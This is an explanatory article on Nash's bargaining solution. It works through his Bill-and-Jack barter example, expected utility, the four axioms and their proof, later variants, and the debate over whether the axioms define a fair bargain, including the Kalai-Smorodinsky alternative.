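# The Nash bargaining solution: what it says about fair division and why it was hard to apply to real negotiations

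## What is a bargaining problem?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one of the many agreements two people could make. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) introduced it. The rule picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains, where each gain is measured from what that person would have without a deal. Nash describes the result both as what two rational people should expect from bargaining and as a "fair bargain", and readers have since taken it both ways.

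A bargaining problem arises when two people can cooperate in more than one way that benefits both, but disagree about which to choose. Nash's examples are a single seller facing a single buyer, two states that trade, and an employer negotiating with a union. He considers only the simpler case in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so each can refuse to deal but cannot threaten to harm the other.

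### Bill, Jack and nine objects

Nash illustrates the problem with two people, Bill and Jack, who own a few things and have no money, so they can only barter. Bill starts with the first five objects in this table and Jack with the other four.

| Object | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
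| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Each column of numbers is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much one person values it. Nash made up the numbers and assumed, for simplicity, that a collection of objects is worth the sum of its parts, so a ball is worth as much to someone without a bat as to someone with one.

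If Bill and Jack do not trade, Bill keeps objects worth 12 to him and Jack keeps objects worth 6 to him. This pair of utilities is called the disagreement point. Nash describes each agreement by how much each person gains over this point, so no deal counts as zero for both. An agreement is any division of the nine objects that both accept. There are 512 possible divisions, and dozens of them would leave both people better off than no deal. The next table lists seven of the 512.

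| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | knife | 4 | 2 |
| book | pen | 8 | 3 |
| book | pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 |
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy | 6 | 7 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen | 2 | 8 |

Bill and Jack would both gain from swapping the book for the knife, but they would both gain more from swapping the book for the pen, and more still from the deal worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Neither of these two swaps is efficient, but the agreements in the last five rows all are. Moving from one efficient agreement to another helps one party and hurts the other, so Bill and Jack disagree about which to choose.

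### From preferences to numbers

Nash could choose 10 as the value Bill places on the pen because Bill is fictional. For a real person, that value has to come from what the person says or does.

Bill likes the deal worth 18 best, then the one worth 14, then the one worth 12, and this ranking is the easiest thing to learn about him. Ordinal utility numbers show only such a ranking, so 3, 2, 1 or 1,000, 5, 4 would serve as well as 18, 14, 12. With cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers also have meaning, and only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts how economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences and seemed to have abandoned utility for good. Almost at once, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought cardinal utility back in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*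 (1944). They did this by looking at how people choose between lotteries, which are prospects that give stated outcomes with stated probabilities.

Nash took over their method and explained it with cars. A certain Mr. Smith knows that he will get a new Buick tomorrow: he has, in Nash's term, a Buick anticipation. If he knows instead that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac, he has a half-Buick, half-Cadillac anticipation. The term covers certainties and lotteries alike. Nash then makes five assumptions about a person's preferences, which in Smith's case come to this:

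1. Offered any two prospects, Smith can say which he prefers, or that he likes them equally.
2. If he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
3. If he likes two prospects equally, he likes any lottery between them just as much.
4. If he ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to him as B.
5. If he likes A and B equally, he does not mind which of them appears as a prize in a larger lottery.

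We can turn preferences into numbers by adding a third prospect, no car, to Nash's two. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac to the Buick and the Buick to no car. We give the Cadillac a utility of 1 and no car a utility of 0. Smith then chooses between the Buick for certain and a lottery that gives him the Cadillac with probability p and otherwise no car. He takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the Buick when p is close to 0. By the fourth assumption, at some value of p he likes the two equally. If that value is 0.7, the Buick's utility is 0.7.

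The coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac can now be given a utility too. By the fifth assumption, Smith will not mind swapping the Buick for the lottery he likes equally, a 0.7 chance of a Cadillac. He then has a one-half chance of a Cadillac outright and a one-half chance of that lottery, which together give him a 0.85 chance of a Cadillac. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 0.85, the average of the Buick's 0.7 and the Cadillac's 1. More generally, the five assumptions guarantee a utility function that gives the higher number to the preferred prospect and gives every lottery the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call that average the lottery's expected utility.

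The 0.7 reflects Smith's choice between risks, not how much he would enjoy driving a Buick. A more cautious man with the same ranking of the three prospects might want a 0.9 chance of the Cadillac before he gave up a certain Buick, and his number for the Buick would then be 0.9. Attitudes to risk therefore enter a bargaining problem from the start, through these numbers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, go further and say that these attitudes determine the outcome in Nash's models.

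The choice of 0 for no car and 1 for the Cadillac was arbitrary. If a utility function u represents Smith's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. His 0, 0.7 and 1 can become 0, 70 and 100, or 20, 34 and 40. On all of these scales the Buick is seven tenths of the way from no car to the Cadillac, just as a given temperature is the same fraction of the way from freezing to boiling in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Squaring the numbers gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which keeps the ranking but wrongly implies that Smith would trade his Buick for a 49 per cent chance of the Cadillac.

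Nash sets each person's utility from no deal at zero, but the unit of each person's scale is still arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would leave them representing the same preferences, so a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack does not mean that Bill has done better out of the deal than Jack.

### Drawing the possible agreements

Nash plots each division of the nine objects as a point, with Bill's gain on the horizontal axis and Jack's on the vertical. The origin, where both gains are zero, represents no deal. The efficient divisions lie along the upper right edge of the plotted points, which falls from (2, 8) through (6, 7), (12, 5) and (14, 4) to (18, 0).

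The dots have gaps between them. All of Bill's numbers are even, so no outright swap can give him a gain of exactly 9, but a lottery can give him an expected gain of 9. The deals at (12, 5) and (6, 7) differ only in who ends up with the knife. If Bill and Jack agree on everything else and toss a coin for the knife, Bill's expected gain is halfway between 12 and 6, which is 9, and Jack's is halfway between 5 and 7, which is 6. The point (9, 6) is halfway along the straight line between the two deals, and a biased coin would move it along that line. The same is true of any two agreements, so once lotteries count as agreements, the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points and has no holes or dents. Mathematicians call such a set convex.

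Some lotteries are poor deals. A coin toss between (18, 0) and (2, 8) is worth (10, 4) on average, and both Bill and Jack would prefer (12, 5). But Nash allows for cases in which the fair bargain is to let chance decide, so that only one of the two bargainers gains in the end. He also makes the technical assumption that the set is compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and includes its own edge. This guarantees that any continuous quantity has a highest value somewhere in the set.

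Formally, a bargaining problem is this filled-in set of utility pairs together with the disagreement point. The pen and the knife are not part of it, because Nash treats the graph as a complete representation of what matters. So a quarrel over toys and a quarrel over wages are the same problem if their graphs are the same.

### The range of bargains before Nash

Economists had long known that trade between two isolated people posed a difficulty. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, trading wages for labour. Most possible contracts between them could be changed to benefit both men. Edgeworth called the set of contracts that could not the contract curve, and this report calls those contracts efficient. The relevant part of the curve runs from the point where Friday would be just as happy working by himself to the point where Crusoe would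 be just as happy without him. Between those points, the two men want to move in opposite directions, and their interests alone don't determine where they will settle, which is why Edgeworth concluded that "contract without competition is indeterminate."

Competition narrows the range. Edgeworth added a second Crusoe and a second Friday and showed that deals near either end then break down, because somebody can leave his partner and make a better arrangement with the others. With an unlimited number of traders on each side, the range shrinks to the outcome of a competitive market, but with only two people it stays as wide as before. According to HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, a page from an online history of economics, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought the rate of exchange between two traders was unique, and Edgeworth replied that many different trades satisfy Jevons's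 own conditions. Ruediger (2026), in *Bargaining Under Bilateral Monopoly*, teaches business students that one seller and one buyer have a range of possible deals rather than a unique price, and that the limits of this range depend on each side's outside options.

For Bill and Jack the zone is the whole upper right edge of the graph, from a gain of 18 for Bill and nothing for Jack to a gain of 8½ for Jack and nothing for Bill. (The half comes from a lottery.)

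Edgeworth disliked this result and looked for a principle an arbitrator could use to choose a deal. He settled on the greatest total utility, the largest sum of the two people's satisfactions. Adding them required a common unit, and he proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no common unit between people. On Nash's figures, the deal at (14, 4) has a total of 18, and no deal has a larger one. If Jack's utility is measured in units a tenth the size, the largest total moves to Jack's end of the range, although neither person's preferences have changed.

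Other economists left the choice of a point to what they vaguely called "bargaining ability", as Binmore and colleagues describe it. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the choice would depend on psychological facts outside their theory. They had worked out what a game is worth to each player only for two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash held that games with room for mutual gain should have such values too. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had already argued for a single point in 1930, as HET Website's *Determinacy Restored* notes. Nash added a derivation from a short list of general conditions, which needs only the set of utility pairs and the disagreement point. For Bill and Jack, his solution gives the deal at (12, 5), where the product of the gains is 60.

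### Nash's four idealisations

Nash acknowledges that he has to idealise the problem to get a definite answer. He assumes that both people are highly rational, that each can accurately compare how much he wants different things, that they are equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

The theory assumes that bargainers are rational and equally skilled. Rational bargainers do not stop at the book-for-knife swap when a better deal for both is available, and assuming equal skill removes the "bargaining ability" that earlier economists had relied on. Real people may not fit either description, but an outsider computing the solution for a real dispute could simply adopt both assumptions as conventions.

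The other two idealisations assume information that no convention can supply. Accurate comparison means that Bill can say whether he would exchange the deal worth 12 for a two-thirds chance of the deal worth 18 and a one-third chance of nothing, and can answer every other such question without contradicting himself. Full knowledge means that Jack knows all of Bill's answers, and Bill all of Jack's. Edgeworth quotes Jevons's description of real bargaining, in which the buyer tries to find out the lowest price the seller would take while hiding the highest price he himself would pay. Nash's bargainers already know each other's preferences and cannot hide their own. A mediator in a real dispute starts without either person's numbers and has to get them from two people who may not know them and may not want to reveal them.

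## How do Nash's axioms pick out one agreement?

Even if everyone knows both people's numbers, as Nash assumes, Bill and Jack still have many efficient agreements to choose from. Nash selects one using axioms rather than a model of their haggling. The axioms are conditions that a rule for choosing agreements should meet in every bargaining problem, and he proves that only one rule meets them all.

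Let S be the set of utility pairs that two people can reach by agreement, and let d = (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement point, the pair they get if they make no deal. A rule f selects one pair, f(S, d), from S for each bargaining problem (S, d). Nash considers only problems in which some agreement would leave both people better off than no deal.

### The four conditions

The first condition is efficiency. If S contains a pair (v₁, v₂) with v₁ > w₁ and v₂ > w₂, then f(S, d) is not (w₁, w₂). In other words, the rule never selects an agreement when another would be better for both people. Nash's reason is that each of them wants to get as much as he can. (Strictly, this allows an agreement that could be improved for one person at no cost to the other, but the four conditions together exclude those too.)

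Symmetry applies when the two people are in interchangeable positions, meaning that d₁ = d₂ and that whenever (a, b) is in S, so is (b, a). The rule must then give them equal utilities, so f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). Nash takes this axiom to express equal bargaining skill.

Scale invariance requires that the agreement not depend on the units and zeros used to measure each person's utility. If we replace each uᵢ in the problem, including the disagreement utilities, with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is any positive number and bᵢ is any number, then the new problem (S′, d′) must satisfy fᵢ(S′, d′) = aᵢfᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of the European Union bargaining with a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. If the Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t and both get zero from no deal, Nash's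 solution is a tariff of ½. Changing the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) doubles its utility from the agreement, but the tariff is still ½.

Scale invariance is not one of the numbered assumptions in Nash's 1950 paper, which has five about individual preferences and three about bargaining. The three about bargaining are the other conditions in this list. Nash only points out that a person's utility function has no fixed unit, so the graph of a bargaining problem has no fixed scale either. Later writers usually make the condition explicit, as Roth (1977) does in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*.

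The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If T contains S, both problems have the same disagreement point, and f(T, d) is in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d). Suppose Bill and Jack have settled on the deal worth (12, 5), in which Jack keeps his hat, and then learn that the hat was never available for trade. This rules out every deal in which Bill gets the hat, but their own deal is still possible, so they should stick with it. Nash argues that if two people would accept an agreement in S as fair when all of T was available, they should also be willing to promise not to look outside S, which would reduce their problem to S. Critics have attacked this condition more than the others.

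### The theorem and its proof

Nash's theorem is that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. Among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than no deal, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

which is the Nash product.

*Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, shows that this rule meets each of the conditions. Raising both gains raises the product, so the rule is efficient. Changing the unit of Jack's utility multiplies every product by the same number, and changing its zero makes no difference because each gain is a difference between two utilities. The agreement with the highest product still has the highest product when other agreements are removed.

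Two different agreements can never share the highest product, because a coin toss between them would have a higher one. For example, (12, 5) and (6, 10) both have a product of 60, but a coin toss between them is worth (9, 7.5), which has a product of 67.5. In a symmetric problem, (a, b) and (b, a) are both possible and have the same product, so the product can only be highest where a and b are equal.

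Showing that no other rule meets the conditions is harder. Efficiency and symmetry determine the answer only for symmetric problems, where it is the highest point on the diagonal u₁ = u₂. Most problems, including Bill and Jack's, are not symmetric. Nash's proof links every problem to a symmetric one in four steps.

1. Set both disagreement utilities to zero and find the point in S with the highest product. Then divide each person's utilities by his gain at that point, so that the point becomes (1, 1). For Bill and Jack, this means dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. By scale invariance, a rule that selects (1, 1) in the rescaled problem must select the original point in the original problem. It remains to show that the rule does select (1, 1).
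2. No point in the rescaled set has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose (3, 0) were available. A lottery with a one-tenth chance of (3, 0) and a nine-tenths chance of (1, 1) would then be available too. It is worth (1.2, 0.9), with a product of 1.08, but the highest product in the set is 1. The same argument works for any point (x₁, x₂) with a sum above 2. A lottery that gives this point with probability ε and otherwise (1, 1) has the product 1 + ε(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ε²(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). When ε is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product is above 1. This step uses only convexity and none of the four conditions.
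3. The line u₁ + u₂ = 2 passes through (1, 1), and the whole set lies on or below it. Because the set is bounded, we can enclose it in a large square that has one side on this line, with (1, 1) at the middle of that side. The square is symmetric about the diagonal. If the square were the set of possible agreements, the rule would have to select a point on the diagonal, by symmetry, and that point would have to be (1, 1), by efficiency.
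4. The rescaled set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must also select (1, 1) from the smaller set.

Nash shows the second step with a diagram instead of algebra. Osborne (2018) writes out the algebra in the lecture slides *ECO2030*, using (½, ½) where Nash uses (1, 1).

Nobody could make most of the agreements in the square, but the argument can use them because the conditions apply to every bargaining problem, including imaginary ones. Once the rule gives an answer for the square, independence requires the same answer for the real problem.

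### Bill and Jack's bargain

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, which are together worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife, which are together worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill therefore gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

We can check this answer against the other 511 divisions without listing them. The next table divides Bill's value for each object by 12 and Jack's by 5, as in the first step of the proof.

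| Object | Bill's value ÷ 12 | Jack's value ÷ 5 | Who ends up with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| whip | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| ball | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| bat | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| box | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| pen | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
| toy | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| knife | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| hat | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

Nash's deal gives each object to the person who has the higher number in its row, so it has the highest total of any division on this scale. The rescaled gains are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, and every other division adds up to less. A lottery can't have a higher total than the best of the divisions it is made from. Two gains that add up to 2 or less have a product of at most 1, and the product is 1 only when both gains are 1. So no division or lottery has a higher product than Nash's deal.

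The closest decision is the ball, which Bill gives to Jack even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

The product rule compares proportions. When the ball goes to Jack, his gain rises from 4 to 5, which multiplies it by 1.25. Bill's gain falls from 14 to 12, which divides it by only about 1.17, so the product goes up. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, write the same test with logarithms: a change is an improvement if the changes in the logarithms of the two gains add up to more than zero. Here Jack's rises by 0.22 and Bill's falls by 0.15. Changing the unit of either person's utility would not change these figures, because it does not affect proportions.

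After giving Jack the book, whip and bat, Bill also gives him the ball because any other way left to raise Jack's utility would lower Bill's by more. Bill loses 2 units of utility for each unit Jack gains from the ball. He would lose 3 per unit by letting Jack keep the knife, 4 by giving up the box or the toy, and 10 by giving up the pen.

### Helmedag's objection

In *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, the economist Fritz Helmedag (2018) thinks that Bill should keep the ball. He lists seven trades in which the two gains add up to 18, the highest possible total, and calls Nash's deal "Pareto-inferior" because its total is 17. But the term normally means inefficient, and Helmedag himself defines a Pareto optimum as a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

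Nash's deal is optimal by that definition. Jack gains 5 from Nash's deal and 4, 2 or 0 from each of Helmedag's seven trades. All seven are better for Bill and worse for Jack than Nash's deal, so none of them dominates it or is dominated by it.

The objection relies on adding Bill's utility to Jack's, but the units determine which deal has the larger total. If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by 2.4, Nash's deal totals 24, and letting Bill keep the ball totals only 23.6. Helmedag argues that the two utilities must share a unit because Nash adds them as well as multiplying them. Nash does add them in his proof, but only after choosing units that turn the solution into (1, 1), which does not imply that Bill and Jack are equally satisfied there. He adds them again for bargaining with money, where he measures both people's gains in money. In the barter example, he calls the two utility functions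 arbitrary.

Helmedag also objects that Bill and Jack could not reach Nash's deal by swapping one object for another, with both gaining each time, because Bill would never give up the ball. Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, had already noted that they can reach it by swapping the book for the knife, the whip for the toy, and then the ball and bat together for the pen. Both gain from every swap, and they end up at (12, 5).

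### What changes with money

Helmedag's objection has more force if Bill and Jack have money. Suppose that each number in the original table is the amount in dollars that the person values as much as the object, and that each extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility. Bill could then keep the ball and pay Jack $1.50, for gains of 12.5 and 5.5. Both would prefer this to the barter deal, so the barter deal is no longer efficient. But money also makes new agreements possible, which changes the bargaining problem and therefore Nash's solution.

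If Bill and Jack can also use money, they can trade the objects to create the largest total gain, 18, and then divide it as they like. The agreements that neither would refuse form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (18, 0) and (0, 18). The triangle is symmetric, so the efficiency and symmetry axioms alone give each of them 9. The product rule gives the same answer, because 9 × 9 is 81, while 10 × 8 is 80 and 12 × 6 is 72.

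Helmedag works out prices that lead to this result. Each object that changes hands sells for the amount halfway between its value to Bill and its value to Jack.

| Object | Seller | Value to seller | Value to buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen | Jack | $1 | $10 | $5.50 |
| toy | Jack | $1 | $4 | $2.50 |
| knife | Jack | $2 | $6 | $4.00 |
| book | Bill | $2 | $4 | $3.00 |

Bill pays $12 and receives $3, a net payment of $9. He trades a book worth $2 to him for objects worth $20 to him, so he gains $9 after the payment. The book is worth exactly as much to Jack as the three objects he gives up, so his gain is the $9 in cash. Bill keeps the ball because he can now give Jack a dollar's worth of utility by paying him a dollar.

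Bill and Jack gain the same number of dollars, but they may not be equally pleased. If we doubled the utility Bill gets from every dollar, the solution would still split the $18 equally because of scale invariance. However, the equal split depends on both men valuing money linearly. If Bill cared less about each extra dollar than the last, his graph would have a different shape and the solution could give him a different sum.

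Weiß and Helmedag point out that Bill gains 9 with money and 12 without it, so he might prefer barter. They also consider what would happen if Bill and Jack agreed on the barter deal first and then bargained over the use of money. The disagreement point would then be (12, 5), and they would split the one remaining dollar of gain equally, ending at (12.5, 5.5). Bill does better here because he has more to fall back on if the talks fail.

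### Replacing efficiency

Roth showed that Nash's theorem still holds if we replace efficiency with individual rationality, which requires only that both people end up better off than with no deal, so f₁(S, d) > d₁ and f₂(S, d) > d₂. Roth proved that any rule that meets this condition, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives must also be efficient.

To see why, suppose that a rule selects the book-for-pen swap, worth (8, 3), although (12, 5) is available. Roth first fills in the set below the efficient edge, so that it includes every pair that gives each person between zero and what he would get from some agreement. Multiplying all of Bill's utilities by 2/3 and all of Jack's by 3/5 then shrinks the set, and every point in the smaller set was already in the original. The point (12, 5) moves to (8, 3), and (8, 3) moves to (5⅓, 1.8). By scale invariance, the rule must now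 select (5⅓, 1.8). But (8, 3) is still available, so by independence the rule must select (8, 3), which is a contradiction.

The argument fails if the rule selects (0, 0), because shrinking the set leaves that point where it is, so Roth requires both people to gain. Nakamura (2023), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality*, recounts that if we require only that neither person ends up worse off than with no deal, two rules meet the conditions, Nash's and the rule that the two people never agree on anything. Nakamura shows that the same two rules remain if we replace this requirement with the condition that small changes in the set of possible agreements never cause large changes in the outcome. Requiring that one person gains something in at least one problem is then enough to exclude permanent disagreement.

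Nakamura drops efficiency because real people sometimes reach inefficient agreements. Roth's argument implies that such people violate more than one of Nash's conditions. If two bargainers always gain something but sometimes settle for (8, 3) when they could have had (12, 5), no rule that describes their behaviour can satisfy both scale invariance and independence.

Another derivation uses only two conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives and midpoint domination. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit this derivation to a 1983 paper by Moulin. Midpoint domination requires that each person get at least what he would expect if a coin toss decided which of them could dictate the deal, with the other still free to refuse. Bill would dictate (18, 0) and Jack (0, 8½), so their expected gains from the coin toss are (9, 4¼). Nash's deal gives both of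 them more. The deal in which Bill keeps the ball fails the condition because Jack gains only 4.

The proof again uses the line from Nash's second step, which runs from (24, 0) to (0, 10) in Bill and Jack's original units. All their possible agreements lie on or below this line. If they could reach every point in the triangle under it, the coin toss would be worth exactly (12, 5). No other point in the triangle gives both of them at least as much, so the rule must select (12, 5) from the triangle. By independence, it must also select (12, 5) from the agreements Bill and Jack can really make.

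### Dropping symmetry

Without symmetry, the other conditions allow many rules. For any weight p between 0 and 1, the weighted Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p).

With p = ½, this is Nash's own solution. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the weighted version in 1972, and Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) gave a simpler derivation.

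If Bill's weight is ⅔ and Jack's is ⅓, the rule selects the agreement that maximizes Bill's gain squared times Jack's gain. Letting Bill keep the ball now scores 14² × 4 = 784 and Nash's deal scores 12² × 5 = 720, so Bill keeps the ball. With money, he would get $12 of the $18. Kalai showed that these rules also follow from the symmetric one if we replicate the bargainers. A weight of ⅔ for Bill has the same effect as a symmetric bargain among three people, two with Bill's utilities and one with Jack's, because the product of their three gains is Bill's gain squared times Jack's.

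Small differences in weight don't always change the agreement. Nash's deal is at a corner of Bill and Jack's graph, so it remains the solution as long as Bill's weight is between 4/9 and 6/11.

De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, list every rule that is efficient, scale invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives, and that leaves neither person worse off than with no deal. These are the weighted Nash solutions and two others, each of which always gives one particular person as much as the other will accept. For Bill and Jack, those two rules select (18, 0) and (0, 8½). We can identify the rule from one simple case. If it splits a dollar 60–40 between two people who value money linearly, its weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and these determine its answer to every other bargaining problem.

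The axioms do not determine the weights, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. According to Anbarci and Sun, economists who model wages and trade often use unequal weights and justify them with a theory in which two people make alternating offers and the more patient one gets the higher weight. But in the same models, they usually assume for simplicity that everyone is equally patient.

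## Are the axioms fair requirements?

Some economists read Nash's theorem as a forecast of what two rational bargainers will agree on, and others read it as advice to an arbitrator about which agreement to recommend. Nash moves between the two readings in a single paragraph and gives no separate argument that the result is just. He argues that a solution should consist of "rational expectations of gain", that two rational people would agree to what both expect, and that the solution therefore also represents the deals they "might agree upon as fair bargains".

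Kıbrıs would judge the Nash solution as a forecast by how well it describes real negotiations, and as a recommendation by whether it helps the parties reach desirable agreements. If real people often break one of its axioms, that is a problem for the forecast, but an arbitrator could still follow the axiom. The forecast might be right even if an axiom leads to unjust deals.

Mariotti notes in *Fair Bargains* that several textbooks present the axioms as principles for a fair arbitrator. Ken Binmore objected in 1992 that this misunderstands Nash's motives, and that other lists of axioms "do make sense as fair arbitration schemes". Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but defends Nash's solution as fair on other grounds.

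### Symmetry

John Harsanyi defended symmetry as a prediction about how rational people bargain. In his view, a rational bargainer won't expect a rational opponent to concede more than he himself would in the same position. Schelling attacked this idea in a 1959 article, which he later reprinted as an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980).

Suppose A and B can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it. Both know that utility is proportional to dollars for each of them. They quickly agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. Schelling asks what mistake B has made. B correctly expected A to demand $80, A correctly expected B to settle for $20, and each knew what the other expected. We could call B irrational for taking less than half, but then symmetry would be part of our definition of rationality, so we could no longer derive it from rationality.

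There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent so that both people get something, and Schelling agrees that A and B need some clue to settle on the same one. Equality is one such clue, but others could lead them both to 80–20, such as a notice on a blackboard reading "A $80, B $20" or the news that two earlier players had split the money that way. Experiments are needed to find out how often equality beats the other clues.

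Schelling also doubts that games between perfectly matched bargainers are worth much study. He compares them to a foot race in which everyone runs equally fast and knows it. Every race would end in a tie, so nobody would bother to run.

Symmetry is much easier to defend as advice to an arbitrator than as a prediction. An arbitrator doesn't have to guess what A and B expect of each other, and a notice on a blackboard doesn't make an 80–20 split in A's favour fair. If all the arbitrator has is a symmetric graph, he can't justify favouring either person.

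But arbitrators usually know more about a negotiation than the graph shows. Suppose Bill and Jack earned $18 on a job where Jack did most of the work, and both value money linearly. The graph is symmetric, so the axioms give them $9 each. An arbitrator who thinks Jack deserves more has to drop symmetry, perhaps by using a weighted Nash solution with weights that reflect the work each did. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to welfarism, the underlying assumption that two negotiations with the same graph must have the same solution.

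### Efficiency

Efficiency is the easiest axiom to accept as a principle of fairness. An arbitrator who broke Nash's version of it would be choosing an outcome when another available outcome was better for both people.

The stricter definition also rules out agreements that could be improved for one person without making the other worse off, so it can conflict with equality. Suppose Bill can gain up to 5 and Jack up to 9, regardless of what the other gains. Nash's solution gives Bill 5 and Jack 9. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself might prefer that each gain 5, even though Jack could gain 4 more without reducing Bill's gain.

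The graph also leaves out everyone except the two bargainers. Two firms that fix prices may reach a deal that is efficient for them but bad for their customers. An arbitrator who cares about the customers must either count them as parties or exclude such deals from the start.

### Options that nobody chooses

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to judge. Suppose Bill and Jack have a dollar to divide and both value money linearly, so they can reach any pair of utilities with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. Nash's solution is (½, ½). Now suppose a new law bars Jack from taking more than 50 cents. The equal split is still possible, so by independence it remains the solution. Jack now gets the most he could get, while Bill gets half of the most he could get.

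In defence of this result, the law only removed deals that the two were not going to make, so it is hard to see why Jack should get less because of it. Independence also protects the arbitrator, because if unchosen options could change the outcome, each side would have a reason to make extreme proposals just to shift it.

*Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* offers another defence. Suppose two people have several issues to settle, and no agreement takes effect until they have settled them all. They could negotiate the issues one at a time or all together, and an arbitrator might reasonably want the same result either way. Among rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, and that meet a monotonicity condition applied issue by issue, only Nash's gives the same result both ways.

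The objection is that an option can support someone's claim to a larger share even if nobody chooses it. Before the new law, Bill and Jack could each hope for the whole dollar, and each gave up half. Under the new law, Bill still gives up half, but Jack gets the most he could hope for.

The reason for the limit seems to matter. An equal split still looks fair if Jack can't take more than 50 cents because his purse is too small, but it looks less fair if he can't because he put in less of the money. The graph is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the graph can treat them differently.

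### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does take account of what each person could hope for. Let a₁ be the highest utility Bill can get from any deal that leaves Jack no worse off than no deal, and define a₂ for Jack in the same way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

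(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂),

so that both people get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. When Bill and Jack can each hope for the whole dollar, this is an equal split. When the law limits Jack to 50 cents, Bill's largest gain is twice Jack's, and the solution moves to (⅔, ⅓).

Kalai and Smorodinsky keep efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replace independence with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, a person should not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other person's largest possible gain stays the same.

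Nash's solution fails this condition. Suppose Bill and Jack can reach (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), along with every lottery among them, and get (0, 0) if they don't agree. Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75), every old agreement is still possible through lotteries among the new corners, and some new ones become possible. Whatever Bill gets, the most Jack can get is at least as much as before. If Bill gets 0.75, for example, Jack can now get 0.775 instead of 0.75. But Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), so Jack gets less even though his opportunities have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises from 0.75 each to about 0.77 each.

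This is also a practical problem, because Jack would have a reason to hide or block the new opportunity. In Nash's defence, moving from 0.77 each to (1, 0.7) raises Bill's gain by 30 per cent and lowers Jack's by only 9 per cent. A rule that protected Jack from any loss would prevent this trade.

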